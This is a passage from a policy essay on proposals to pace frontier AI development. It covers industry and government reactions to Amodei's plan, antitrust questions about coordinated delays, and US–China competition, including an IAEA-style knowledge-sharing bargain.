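Amodei's rivals were friendlier to his September essay than their competition might suggest. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, which he said had been a major topic at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. He also said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Agreeing in principle commits Altman to little, but outsiders can hold him to the promise about evaluators.

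Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the idea, then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker form of pacing, because developers would lose the sales that a stronger model brings but could still compete over what they run internally.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins," which leaves no room for welcoming a rival's success. Yet later in September the White House obtained a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies including Anthropic pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord covers oversight but doesn't set a common pace, which developers have found harder to promise.

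On 30 November, the day Amodei published his sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a statement that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that they gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. If the commitment is sincere, it rules out giving up control to win the race, but each company would still judge for itself whether it is in control.

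### Protecting the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to Amodei setting the pace while his company is winning. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. The suspicion is reasonable because the leader stays in the lead if everyone slows down equally, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A leader gives up more when it slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November.

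Whether a rule protects the leader depends partly on which companies it requires to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plans, the leader normally waits while the follower catches up. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is similar in that it covers only models that advance the frontier. A law with the same scope would shrink the leader's advantage by letting a follower use its newest model immediately, whereas a law that made every company near the frontier wait equally would preserve their existing order.

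Tech Trenches argues that a company can manage government testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait after an $81 billion share sale, but that a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would find them much harder to bear. Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they spare most small firms but not the few that might become serious competitors. Public funding for evaluators would help, as public money helped vaccine companies.

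Tech Trenches also compares Amodei's essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that leaked in October. The draft would have overridden some state rules on AI and let the government ask a court to stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of great harm. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. By then, an Anthropic policy lead had said that the company would change the draft's language on state law. This is awkward for Anthropic, though in giving way to criticism it is moving toward its public position.

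Thezvi raises a different problem with a careful company's wish to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but says that the leading company can pull others toward good practices more strongly. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't in front can still do this, though less powerfully. Thezvi concludes that Anthropic could set its example from second place. It would lose some influence, but a company whose concern was safety could reasonably accept that.

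Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Companies that agree to delay their products look very much like a cartel, even if they want to prevent a disaster, and customers lose something whatever the motive. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, suggests an industry body with narrow exemptions, modelled on a section of the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. The body would share safety practices, pay for independent checks and enforce coordinated delays.

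A narrow antitrust exemption could cover the timing of dangerous research and exclude prices, making it harder to use as cover for an ordinary cartel. Companies may also be able to slow down without an exemption, because American antitrust law mainly forbids agreements between competitors. Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to delay its own pretraining. If evaluators published what they saw, each company could slow down in response to the others, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. This would take longer and be less certain to work than an agreement.

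### China and the price of restraint

Amodei denies that Anthropic is in the race Kosoy defended. His "race to the top," he writes, doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." But one reason he gives against pausing, in the same essay, is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." This is more adversarial than Kosoy's position because it concerns who builds AI as well as whether they can align it. He would presumably object even to an aligned Chinese system, which would satisfy her.

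Under his plan, American companies would coordinate with one another, while the United States would talk to China about safety and try to stay ahead of it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening protection against the theft and copying of models. The restrictions serve the pacing plan because a larger lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. But the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

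Plan A includes China from the start, which answers this complaint but makes the plan harder to carry out. As a smaller step, the White House has already set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's essay. The channel helps each side learn about accidents but doesn't reduce the reward for being first.

*The IAEA Solution*, an older proposal, would give countries that are behind in AI a reason to hold back by offering them knowledge in exchange for restraint. It follows the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered states help with civilian nuclear energy if they didn't pursue nuclear weapons. The IAEA, the agency in the paper's title, provides much of this help. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

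A leading country can persuade a laggard not to race by sharing knowledge, even when paying it would fail. Suppose the laggard is one year behind, and the leader offers it a large sum each year not to race. After three years of restraint, the laggard is four years behind and no longer a threat, so the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader shares its knowledge instead, the laggard stays about one year behind and can start racing again if the sharing stops, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager, who modeled the proposal, find that such bargains can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

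However, when the prize for being first is large, the bargain works only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. A laggard that is too close presumably won't give up because it has a good chance of winning, and one that is too far behind can't make the leader bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic may be too close, since they are a few months apart at most. Alberto thinks China is far behind, and if he is right, the United States may see little reason to offer it anything.

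Stafford and Trager's bargain also requires the leader to control what it offers. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying its models through fraudulent accounts obtained useful knowledge without promising anything in return. Better protection against copying would therefore strengthen a future offer, if the leader meant to make one. The leader could most easily offer alignment methods with low spillover, since they make the other side's systems safer without bringing it much closer to winning. A laggard that wants to catch up might reject such an offer for the same reason.
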